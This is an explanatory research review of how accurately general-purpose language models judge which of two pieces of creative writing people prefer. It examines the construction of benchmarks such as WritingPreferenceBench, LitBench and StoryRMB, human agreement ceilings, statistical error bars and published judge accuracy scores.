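# How reliable are general-purpose language models as zero-shot preference judges across writing genres and languages?

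## What a zero-shot preference judge is and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. The chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A user can also paste in two stories, ask which is better and get an answer within seconds. Researchers call a task "zero-shot" when the model gets neither training nor worked examples for it, so a zero-shot preference judge is a general-purpose language model that picks the better of two texts without that preparation. Much of the literature calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread from 2023 onwards, largely because a model's judgments cost far less than a human reader's. Researchers have to measure whether the two agree, and the result depends a good deal on the kind of writing and on whose preferences are used as the standard.

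### From two texts to a verdict

Each test uses a preference pair, which is two texts that answer the same writing request, one of which people preferred. The preferred text is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". A script copies the request and both texts into a single message, labels the texts A and B, and adds an instruction on what to compare and how to answer. The script then searches the model's reply for a letter and checks it against the human choice, which the model is not shown.

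Suppose a model has to judge two versions of the first two sentences of a story about a man who returns a library book forty years late. Text A is "Harold had carried the guilt of that overdue book for forty long years. Today, with trembling hands and a hopeful heart, he would finally set things right." Text B is "By Harold's arithmetic the fine now came to more than the car. He parked across from the library and waited for a librarian he didn't know to come on shift." The model must choose the better opening and write a sentence of reasoning, followed by the word "Preferred" and a letter. It might reply that A makes the emotional stakes clear while B leaves Harold's feelings vague, and finish with "Preferred: A". The script keeps only the letter, so if the human readers preferred B, the judge is wrong on this pair, however sensible its reasoning sounds.

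The wording of the instruction varies between studies. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) told the models to choose on creativity, style and emotional resonance when judging WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 expert-labelled pairs in English and Chinese. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a prompt that names no criteria and requests only a verdict on which reply better fulfils the instruction. For *LitBench*, which uses pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) drafted six prompts, three of which asked which story would collect more upvotes. They tried the prompts on 500 labelled pairs and kept the best one for each family of models. Even a "zero-shot" score can therefore depend partly on human labels, although the model itself learned nothing from them.

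A judge's verdict can also vary by chance, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Ying and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the model take the most likely word every time. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a common trick for steadier ratings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. A judge that would pick text A in 60 runs out of 100 may pick it in all 100 at temperature zero, which hides the variation without making the verdict better supported. Miller prefers asking several times and averaging the answers.

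Sometimes the script finds no verdict in a reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports one such test of three models, in which 2.5% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and none from its successor, GPT-4, broke the required format. The order of the texts can also change a verdict, so careful studies run each pair in both orders.

A preference judge compares two texts rather than giving each a mark out of ten. *UniCreative* (2026), a method for training models to write, gives the usual reason, which is that an 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed point of reference, whereas in a comparison each text serves as the reference for the other. The drawback is that the number of pairings grows quickly, from 45 for ten competing models to 4,950 for a hundred.

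### What people do with the verdicts

Language models were first used as preference judges to rank models. Zheng and colleagues gave six models 80 questions, had language models compare the answers, and reported how often each model won. Developers also use language models' judgments to sort data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had two language models separately label answers as accurate or not, and kept a label only when both models agreed. According to Lambert, many developers now have language models produce preference data that people would once have supplied.

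The most consequential use of a preference judge is in training writing models. In mathematics and programming, a checker can test whether an answer is right, and developers can reward the model accordingly. *StoryAlign* (2026) points out that writing has no standard solution to check against, so developers use a judge's verdicts instead. The model writes several stories, the judge picks among them, and training makes stories like the winners more likely. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) and *UniCreative* both use this method, with judges specially trained for the task. A consistent bias in the judge misplaces a few competitors in a ranking, but it does more harm in training because the model learns to write whatever the bias rewards, such as padded stories if the judge favours length.

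### Models trained to judge

The main alternative to a prompted general-purpose model is a reward model, which developers train on preference data to score or compare texts, usually for use in training another model. Two designs of reward model matter for writing.

A sequence classifier reads the request and one text, and outputs a single number. Lambert describes the standard construction: take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last word into a score, r. The training rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing through gives

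P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then adjusts the model to make the human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If both texts get the same score, the model gives the human's choice a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen text scores 2 higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes are penalised most. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both would not change it. The classifier scores each text separately, so their order cannot affect the result.

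A generative reward model writes out its verdict, much as a prompted judge does. *Think-RM* (2025) defines such models as language models trained to evaluate responses through reasoning in ordinary language, though in practice the reasoning is optional. Fein and colleagues trained one version that outputs only the letter A or B and another that gives an explanation first. On ordinary chat requests, models in the *RM-R1* (2025) family, which Ying and colleagues tested on writing, first generate a list of criteria and then evaluate the candidate answers against it. Their developers trained them first to imitate high-quality chains of reasoning, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

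A generative reward model, unlike a prompted chatbot, has been trained on preference pairs for the purpose of judging. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, and Lambert uses "generative reward modeling" for both. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because most general-purpose models have already had some training on human feedback, which Zheng and colleagues gave as a reason to expect agreement with people. But that training shaped how the models answer users and did not specifically train them to pick the better of two texts.

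### Counting agreement

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the judge picks the chosen text. For N pairs,

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ c_i,

where c_i is 1 if the judge picks the chosen text of pair i and 0 if it does not. For a sequence classifier, "picks" means that the chosen text gets the higher score. Tossing a coin gives 50%.

The 50% baseline applies only to pairs. *RewardBench 2* asks a model to pick the one good answer out of four, where guessing gives 25%, so its scores aren't directly comparable to pairwise ones. A model that picks the better answer in 80% of pairs would pick the best of four only about 51% of the time, if its three comparisons were independent. Allowing ties also changes the baseline. With three possible outcomes (A, B or a tie), a random judge agrees with a random person a third of the time.

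Measured accuracy also depends on which pairs happen to be sampled. For answers scored as right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of pairs. The true accuracy should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. The sizes below are for WritingPreferenceBench's English half, its Chinese half, and its smallest Chinese genres. Published scores for those genres move in steps of one eleventh, which implies 11 pairs each.

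| Pairs | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Scores compatible with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1.4 points | 47% to 53% |
| 600 | 2.0 points | 46% to 54% |
| 11 | 15 points | 20% to 80% |

So 56% on the English pairs is a real, if small, departure from guessing, while 70% on eleven pairs is not evidence of much.

The formula is unreliable for samples as small as eleven. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed in simulations that it usually makes the error bars too narrow and can produce impossible ones. For a judge that gets 2 of 11 pairs right, it gives a range of −5% to 41%. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older correction, which gives 5% to 48% for the same result.

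Two refinements from Miller matter when reading rankings of judges. Pairs that share a writing request aren't independent, so the true standard error can be much larger than the formula gives; on one reading test with grouped questions, it was three times as large. Two judges tested on the same pairs should also be compared pair by pair. If they tend to be right on the same pairs, much of the noise cancels out, and a smaller gap in accuracy becomes meaningful.

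If a judge must choose one text from each pair, guessing would give it an accuracy of about 50%. A score well below that suggests that the judge systematically favours the texts that readers rejected. On 1,200 pairs, for example, a score of 40% is seven standard errors below guessing. Such a judge has picked up something that correlates with human preference, and reversing all its verdicts would give 60% accuracy. If ties or unreadable replies count as misses, however, guessing itself scores below 50%. An overall score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is guessing, because a judge that scores 70% on one kind of writing and 30% on another would also average 50% if there were equally many pairs of each.

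### Why writing is a harder test than chat

The method became popular because of 2023 results from Zheng and colleagues. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to general chat questions that ranged from mathematics to travel blogs. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, so a cheap automatic judge seemed to be as good as another person.

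The 85% figure excludes ties, however, and counts a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. This leaves 859 of 1,343 votes. With all votes included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other (63%). Agreement also rose with the gap between the competing models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairings, so easy pairs account for part of the 85%.

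Chat answers often contain definite errors that a judge can catch, such as a wrong sum or an ignored instruction, but two competent stories may contain none. WritingPreferenceBench screens out texts with serious errors of grammar or fact so that the judge must decide on taste. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) tested both kinds of judgment on the same 30 pairs of texts. A prompted judge agreed with a human reviewer 63.3% of the time about which text followed the instructions better, and 40.0% of the time about which was better writing. Ties were allowed, so 40% is not below chance. The gap is wide and in the expected direction, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the sample was small and each pair had one reviewer.

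Readers also differ in taste, so a judge can agree with one group and not another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one language model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of two groups, three experts and five paid online workers. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality being rated, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the online workers. Each worker's ratings correlated at above 0.6 with those of the other four, so the workers were not clicking at random. The experts' ratings predicted the workers' no better than the model's did. Although this study used news summaries, an accuracy figure for stories or poems also measures agreement with the particular people who labelled the pairs.

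## How people's preferences become the answer key

Whoever builds a test set has to decide which people choose between the texts, what they should look for, and which pairs to discard because the choice was unclear. The WritingPreferenceBench paper describes these steps in detail, but some of the finished data doesn't match the description.

### From writing requests to preference pairs

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying and colleagues began by compiling 51 categories of writing from the category lists of established writing communities. They sorted these into eight genres: functional documents, promotional writing, non-fiction, fiction, funny writing, poetry, scripts and role-playing. Fiction covers fifteen categories, from fairy tales to military stories, while poetry, scripts and role-playing are one category each.

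Two creative writing instructors drafted a blueprint of two or three sentences for each category. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the blueprints into full requests, and the instructors sent back the ones they disliked, usually for three to five rounds, until both approved. One request asks for a modern poem about an old refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen that no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard. The poem must open with the fridge's sound, smell and appearance, and treat it as a guardian of family memories.

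Twenty language models then each answered every request five times, at a temperature of 0.8 so that the answers would vary. This produced up to 100 texts per request. Some of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, later served as judges too. An automated filter removed about 15% of the answers for incomprehensible grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.

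The developers then hired 11 annotators through a professional annotation service, four for English and seven for Chinese. The project page for *Beyond Correctness* describes them as having professional writing backgrounds, but the entry requirements in the paper are more modest: fluency in the language, familiarity with the genres, and a test in which candidates critiqued sample texts. The annotators trained for eight hours, partly by scoring 50 practice texts and discussing their disagreements. Training like this makes people more consistent, but it also means their later agreement reflects a standard they learned together as well as their own taste.

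Each annotator scored texts separately, from 0 to 3. A 3 meant original work that a literary magazine might publish, and a 2 meant competent but predictable writing, like a standard university essay. Formulaic or flawed texts got a 1, and unusable ones got a 0. The annotators also had criteria for each genre, such as whether a story shows events through action and dialogue instead of just telling the reader about them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Zou and Xu object that such lists fix in advance what can count as good, while strong creative work may have merits that nobody thought to list. A story that succeeds by telling would be an example.

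Finally, the developers turned the scores into preference pairs. They kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts had no confounding difference, such as a large gap in length.

The two-out-of-three rule is weaker than it sounds. If three people must each pick one of two texts, at least two will always agree, even if they all choose at random. These annotators could also give both texts the same score, so the rule does remove some pairs, but the minimum gap probably does more to exclude close calls. In the final English pairs, the chosen texts average 2.91 and the rejected texts 1.60, while the Chinese averages are 2.56 and 1.12.

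Those low scores for rejected texts are a problem for the claim that the benchmark isolates taste. Under the scoring guide, annotators could give a 1 to an answer that was in the wrong language, followed a rigid template, or dropped technical words into an ordinary story. The general criteria also cover grammar and word limits, and the non-fiction criteria cover factual accuracy. The automated filter had already caught the worst cases, but annotators could still mark a text down for faults it had missed. So the preference in some pairs probably depends on a fault that a careful proofreader could point to. Such pairs may be more common in Chinese, where the typical rejected text scored a 1, but Ying and colleagues don't report how many there are.

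The stated number of pairs per category is also wrong. The developers report at least 20 pairs for each category in each language. That would require 2,040 pairs (51 categories × 20 pairs × 2 languages), but there are only 1,800. Their reported average of 35.3 pairs per category is correct only if it combines both languages. Chinese poetry, its own category, is one of the genres with only about 11 pairs.

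### Are the pairs matched for length?

If the better text is usually the longer one, a judge can score well just by preferring long texts. Ying and colleagues describe their pairs as matched for length, but their own word counts contradict this.

| | Chosen, mean | Rejected, mean | Chosen, median | Rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,450 | 840 | 962 | 792 |
| Chinese | 1,874 | 1,458 | 1,341 | 1,219 |

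The difference between the two mean lengths is also the average difference within pairs. The winning English text was therefore on average 610 words longer than the text it beat, a gap equal to 73% of the rejected mean. In Chinese the gap was 415 words, or 28%. The pairs as a whole were not closely matched in length.

The medians are closer together (21% apart in English and 10% in Chinese), so a minority of very long chosen texts must account for much of the gap. The chosen English texts also vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones. Ying and colleagues see this as a sign of creative quality, because they think mediocre writing converges on a formula while good writing varies in length. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the annotators favored longer texts or if the more capable models wrote more.

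The share of pairs in which the longer text won is missing. That share is the score a judge would get by always picking the longer text, and it would be easy to compute from the full dataset. It can't be worked out from the average lengths, because a few very long texts could account for most of the difference. Without it, we can't rule out that a score modestly above 50% on the English pairs is partly due to length.

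### Reddit votes as labels

LitBench gets its labels from people who were reading for fun. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post story ideas, other users write stories based on them, and readers upvote the ones they like. Fein and colleagues treat the story with more upvotes as the preferred one.

Raw vote counts are a poor answer key because stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes. The developers therefore kept only pairs in which the winner was posted after the loser. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time, so they grouped the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This control is much stricter than the one in WritingPreferenceBench. A model they trained on pairs without it strongly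 preferred the longer story in most cases.

The test set has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories averaging 550 words. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then pours out shampoo and starts washing her hair. It beat a story in which Satan finally defeats God and the scene turns out to be an asylum.

The votes depend at least partly on the stories themselves. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. They also trained a small model on interpretable features of the texts, and it picked the winner in 61.2% of pairs it hadn't seen. The most useful features included introspection, emotional resonance and shifts in tone. But a twist that forum readers enjoy may not impress an editor, and voters didn't have to read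 both stories in a pair or compare them.

### Expert rankings and presumed winners

The Writing Quality Benchmark has a better claim to expert labels, but a weaker one than its description suggests. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) assembled it from five datasets in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* and class four of them as expert-labelled, but experts compared the texts in only two of those four.

| Part | Distinct pairs | Where the label comes from |
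|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | 72 | Three experts ranked a *New Yorker* story and three model-written versions |
| LAMP | 603 | Three professional writers ranked versions of AI-written passages |
| Style Mimic | 150 | The developers presumed that an award-winning author's original beats a student's imitation |
| Synthetic Mirror | 560 | The developers presumed that an award-winning author's original beats a model's imitation |
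| LM Arena | 1,959 | Visitors to a public chatbot site voted |

The benchmark's advertised size of 4,729 includes every pair in the first four parts twice, once in each order. If each pair is counted once, the public votes make up 59% of the data. But the overall score is the plain average of the five parts, so the 72 pairs from Art or Artifice, which come from just twelve prompts, count for as much as the 1,959 votes. The two parts with presumed keys make up 40% of the score.

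People who don't know the author may not judge Alice Munro's writing better than a chatbot's imitation of it, though it seems reasonable to presume that it is. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recounts two related hoaxes. In 1975 the publisher Houghton Mifflin turned down a retyped copy of *Steps*, a Jerzy Kosinski novel that had won the National Book Award. In 2007 only one of eighteen readers recognised openings by Jane Austen, and the rest sent standard rejections. These hoaxes don't prove much, because publishers also reject books for commercial reasons, and the letter rejecting *Steps* praised its style.

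A more serious problem is that a judge can match the Synthetic Mirror labels without judging quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the benchmark. It got every Synthetic Mirror pair right, since the human text always wins there. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, it did no better than guessing. A high score on the mirror pairs may therefore only mean that a judge recognises AI prose and picks the other text.

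### Models that help to write the key

StoryRMB, the test set in *StoryAlign*, uses language models to produce some of its labels. Each of its 1,133 items has one chosen story and three rejected ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The labels come from three procedures.

For 624 story ideas, four language models each wrote a story, and four other models scored the results. The developers then measured how well the four scoring models agreed, using Kendall's tau:

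τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. People ranked the stories from scratch for the 230 items where the average tau between the models was below 0.6. For the other 394, people checked a ranking based on the models' average scores. An annotator who couldn't decide left the models' ranking in place.

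The remaining 509 items each contain one human story from r/WritingPrompts, the same forum that LitBench draws on, and three by models. The developers presumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They started with 600 such items and dropped 91 because the annotators were unsure. That accounts for all 600, so the annotators apparently never disagreed with the presumption. This is a little suspicious, given how often readers in other studies prefer AI-written text. People may be more likely to approve an answer they are given than to choose it themselves.

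On about a third of StoryRMB, a judge's score partly measures agreement with other language models. Four models had already agreed on these items, which probably makes them easier for a fifth model to judge. One automatic scoring method that the developers tested picked the chosen story in 94% of the items with only AI-written stories, but in 54% of those that included a human-written one. The gap is consistent with this, but part of it could also come from a bias against human writing, and the 94% also covers items that people ranked from scratch.

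### The human ceiling

All four benchmarks treat one text in each item as the right answer. But if readers often disagree about which text is better, no judge can match them all. The human ceiling is how often one person agrees with other people on the same pairs. A judge with 60% accuracy is doing badly if people agree 90% of the time, but about as well as a person if they agree 60% of the time.

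Pooling several readers' choices into one label complicates the comparison. Suppose that on every pair, each reader independently has a 70% chance of picking the text that most people would prefer. Two such readers will agree with each other 58% of the time. A majority vote of three readers will pick the popular text 78% of the time. A fourth reader would then match the majority label on 61% of pairs, while a judge that always picked the popular text would match it on 78%. A judge can therefore exceed the human ceiling, because predicting what the average reader likes is enough to beat a typical reader.

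In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show that studies often measure a judge against a pooled label but measure people against one another, which makes the judge look better. In the example above, this would mean comparing the judge's score with 58% instead of 61%. They instead hold out one human rater at a time and score that person against the rest of the panel. They applied this method to ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. On all three, the best judge from the original study fell below the human baseline overall.

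He and colleagues also found that judges can seem better than people on the items people dispute most, partly because the researchers picked those items for the disagreement among the same raters the judges are compared with. When they put a held-out person in the judge's place, that person gained the same kind of advantage on disputed code summaries. WritingPreferenceBench would have the opposite problem. It kept pairs on which its annotators agreed, so using agreement among those annotators to set the ceiling would make it look too high. A fair figure would need new readers.

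### How much readers agree

Most studies report agreement as a coefficient that corrects for chance, commonly Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa (κ) or Krippendorff's alpha (α). A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If readers choose between two texts and pick each side equally often, a kappa of 0.41 means two readers agree on about 70% of pairs of texts, and 0.08 means they agree on about 54%.

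Both values come from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The study showed pairs of literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, to 28 readers with creative writing training and 516 college-educated general readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students compare 60 pairs of AI-written stories. The other figures below come from a collection in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026).

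| What readers judged | Readers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of literary excerpts | 28 trained writers | κ = 0.41 |
| Quality of literary excerpts | 516 general readers | κ = 0.08 |
| Closely matched AI stories | 7 students | α = 0.07 |
| Tests of craft in 48 short stories | Experts | κ = 0.27 |
| Funniness of 80 short texts | 7 joke writers | α = 0.40 |
| Readability of 30 passages | 7 raters | κ = 0.50 (median) |
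| Suspense in 200 stories | 5 raters | α = 0.52 to 0.57 |

The coefficients aren't strictly comparable because they come from different formulas and tasks. But readers seem to agree more on specific properties, such as suspense or readability, than on overall quality. The 48 short stories also appear to be the ones in the Art or Artifice part of the Writing Quality Benchmark, so even the benchmark's most expert labels are for texts that experts often disagree about.

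Agreement depends on the texts as well as the readers. The seven students agreed on only 53.8% of the closely matched pairs, barely more than chance. An earlier team used the same rubric on stories that differed more in quality and reported an alpha of about 0.72. Those readers scored stories from 1 to 5, while the students had to choose between two stories, so the closeness of the stories may not fully explain the lower agreement. The excerpt study offers a cleaner comparison, in which agreement among the trained writers about quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 when the AI excerpts came from models that had received extra training on a particular author's books.

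Careful readers can still disagree often. The students' typical time per pair ranged from about two to seven minutes, and each student tended to give weight to the same qualities from one pair to the next. But their tastes differed. One preferred the stories by "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, 80% of the time, while another preferred them only 37% of the time.

Groups of readers can also differ in this way. In the excerpt study, the trained writers strongly preferred human writing to the output of ordinary prompted models, while the general readers preferred the AI's. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar divide across earlier studies and identifies two main types of reader. One type, largely lay readers, values accessible text and rich language. Synthetic Mirror's presumption that the human original is better would therefore match the trained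 writers' preferences far more closely than the general readers'.

Overall rankings based on public votes may hide even more variety in taste. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who voted on a chatbot comparison site. Their individual rankings of the models had an average correlation of just 0.04 with the overall ranking. Another way of calculating the individual rankings raised this to 0.43, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are too low to suggest that the voters share one taste.

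However, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* quotes a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, which reported "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Fein and colleagues likewise cite psychological research from 1982 as a reason to think that a model can learn creative quality. These findings may still be consistent with the low figures. Teenagers' work probably varies more in quality than polished AI stories do. Averaging over a panel also makes ratings look more reliable. In the news summaries that Narayanan analysed, the reliability of coherence ratings was 0.49 for one online worker and 0.83 for the average of five. Experts as a group may therefore rank writing quite consistently even when two individual experts often disagree.

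Scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. A judge that scores 65% on one benchmark and 75% on another may be equally good on both, if readers agree more about the second set of pairs.

A published ceiling would help resolve this, but WritingPreferenceBench, the Writing Quality Benchmark and StoryRMB don't have one. Ying and colleagues measured agreement at the end of their annotators' training but don't report the result. LitBench's labels can't provide a ceiling, because vote totals don't record how any one reader would choose between two stories. Its developers recruited 46 online workers for a separate study, but those workers compared newly generated stories. The student study and Zheng and colleagues' study of chat answers both report reader agreement for the same pairs that their model judges evaluated. The excerpt study reports agreement for two kinds of reader,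 so it is a useful guide to what the ceiling for literary writing might be, though its pairs don't come from the four benchmarks.

### What a score on each benchmark can tell us

A good score on WritingPreferenceBench suggests that a judge shares the standards of a small, trained group of annotators, at least when one AI-written text is clearly better than another by their rubric. It can't show that the judge would recognise good human writing, and the difference in length makes it unclear how much of the score reflects quality. LitBench is the better test of whether a judge can predict what people enjoy in short human-written fiction. It controls carefully for length and timing, but it still reflects the taste of one forum rather than a general standard, and it doesn't cover essays, advertisements or Chinese.

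The Writing Quality Benchmark is most informative when its parts are scored separately. LAMP and Art or Artifice test agreement with experts, and Style Mimic tests whether a judge can tell an admired author from a skilled imitator when both are human. The average over all five parts is hard to interpret because a judge could raise it by getting better at spotting AI text. On StoryRMB, the 230 items that people ranked from scratch are the best evidence of agreement with human readers. The items that models initially ranked are poorly suited to identifying a judge that notices something those models missed, because its correct answers could be marked wrong.

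## Overall accuracy of language model judges on writing

*Beyond Correctness* contains the broadest test of prompted judges on writing, in which 14 general-purpose models, all released in 2025, judged every pair in WritingPreferenceBench. Ying and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 53.9% and call it "statistically indistinguishable from random chance". The individual judges' scores don't support that description.

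### Fourteen judges on WritingPreferenceBench

| Judge | Developer | English, % | Chinese, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | ByteDance | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | Anthropic | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| Doubao-1.6-thinking | ByteDance | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Doubao-1.6-thinking-agent | ByteDance | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 57.5 | 52.2 |
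| o4-mini | OpenAI | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | Anthropic | 55.7 | 52.8 |
| Doubao-1.5-Lite | ByteDance | 53.7 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 49.3 | 52.0 |
| Doubao-1.6-flash | ByteDance | 49.3 | 45.8 |
| Seed 1.6 | ByteDance | 48.3 | 45.5 |
| o3, high effort | OpenAI | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The reported mean is slightly off. These scores average 53.7% if the two languages are weighted equally, and 54.3% if every pair is. The error is small, but the scores vary too much for any single mean to summarize them well. Doubao-1.5-Pro agreed with the annotators on more than two-thirds of the English pairs, while o3 agreed on little more than two-fifths of the Chinese ones.

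ByteDance researchers helped build the benchmark, and a ByteDance model came first in English. Favouritism seems unlikely to explain this, because two of the company's newer models scored below 50% in both languages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost as high as the winner.

### Are the judges guessing?

A judge that guessed on the English pairs would score between 47.2% and 52.8% about 95% of the time. Nine of the 14 judges scored above that range, four within it and one (Qwen3-235B) below it. On the Chinese pairs, the range is 46% to 54%, and five judges scored above it, five within it and four below it.

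Of the 28 scores, 19 fall outside their bands, while only one or two should if every judge were guessing in both languages. Some of the 19 are borderline, such as Doubao-1.6-thinking's 54.2% in Chinese. A stricter threshold that accounts for running 28 tests at once leaves 12 scores that guessing can't plausibly explain.

The true bands may be wider, because some pairs may share a writing request. If they were three times as wide, as in Miller's reading test, four English scores and two Chinese scores would still be clearly above chance, and no score would be clearly below it.

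The judges' scores also vary far more than they would if the judges were guessing. Their English scores have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, while random guessing by fourteen judges would produce one of about 1.4. The English and Chinese scores come from separate sets of pairs, so luck on one set wouldn't carry over to the other, yet the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.81.

Even the mean accuracy of 53.9% is distinguishable from chance. A single judge with that accuracy on 1,800 pairs would be 3.3 standard errors above 50%, and averaging over several judges can't make the standard error larger. Only the Chinese mean of 52.0% can reasonably be called indistinguishable from chance, and it combines judges that agreed with the annotators on most pairs with judges that disagreed on most.

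A judge with 56% accuracy beats chance but still prefers the text that people rejected in 44 of every 100 comparisons, which is a high error rate for a training signal. Even the judge with the best English score is wrong in nearly one of every three comparisons, and part of that score may be due to text length.

### What a score below 50% means

Five of the 28 scores are below their chance bands, which guessing alone is unlikely to produce.

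Unreadable replies are one possibility. Suppose the script finds no verdict in a share u of the replies and counts them as wrong, and the judge is right on a share a of the rest. Then

score = a × (1 − u).

If o3 was guessing on the Chinese pairs, 16% of its replies would have to be unreadable to lower its accuracy to 42.0%. If it was as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% would have to be unreadable. Those are high rates, although a model that reasons at length can reach its output limit before giving a verdict. Ying and colleagues do not report a failure rate.

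The order of the texts is a less convincing explanation. A judge that always picks the first text will score the share of pairs in which the chosen text came first. If the order was random, that share was close to half, so a preference for one position would pull a score towards 50% but not past it. Order could produce a score of 42% only if the chosen texts were in the judge's less favoured position in well over half of the pairs.

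The remaining possibility is that the judges tend to prefer writing the annotators disliked. The results on Chinese promotional writing hint at this, since all 14 judges scored below 50% there. Random parsing failures would be unlikely to lower every judge's score on the same kind of text, but a shared preference for something the annotators disliked easily could.

The Writing Quality Benchmark shows much more clearly that a model can prefer the opposite of what a benchmark counts as better. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the award-winning author's original over a model's imitation in only 7.5% of the Synthetic Mirror comparisons. Each pair appears in both orders, so always choosing the same position would have produced 50%. Unreadable replies can't explain the result either, since GPT-4o scored 55% on the benchmark's public votes. GPT-4o could evidently tell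 the two kinds of text apart almost every time and preferred the imitation. In one comparison, a model preferred its own version of a restaurant scene to the original by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, calling its version "tighter and more focused" and praising the emotional depth.

That result comes from comparing human writing with AI writing, but WritingPreferenceBench contains only AI writing. A closer comparison is LAMP, where professional writers ranked AI-written passages and edited versions of them. All four prompted models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested on it scored between 38% and 41%, again with both orders included. So judges can disagree with professionals quite consistently even when the texts are versions of the same AI draft. A low score on WritingPreferenceBench may well reflect the judges' taste, but there is no way to separate taste from lost verdicts without the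 judges' replies.

### A second run in 2026

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, retested part of WritingPreferenceBench with mostly newer models. Their collection, LongJudgeBench, also covers research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. For creative writing they sampled 263 of the 1,800 pairs, showed each pair in both orders, and averaged the two results. They counted failed replies as wrong. These are the scores with a plain prompt that gives the judge no list of criteria:

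| Judge | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 |

With 263 pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so scores between 44% and 56% are consistent with guessing. The top five models score above that range, but the sample is too small to rank them with much confidence. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o-mini, although it is far more capable on most tasks.

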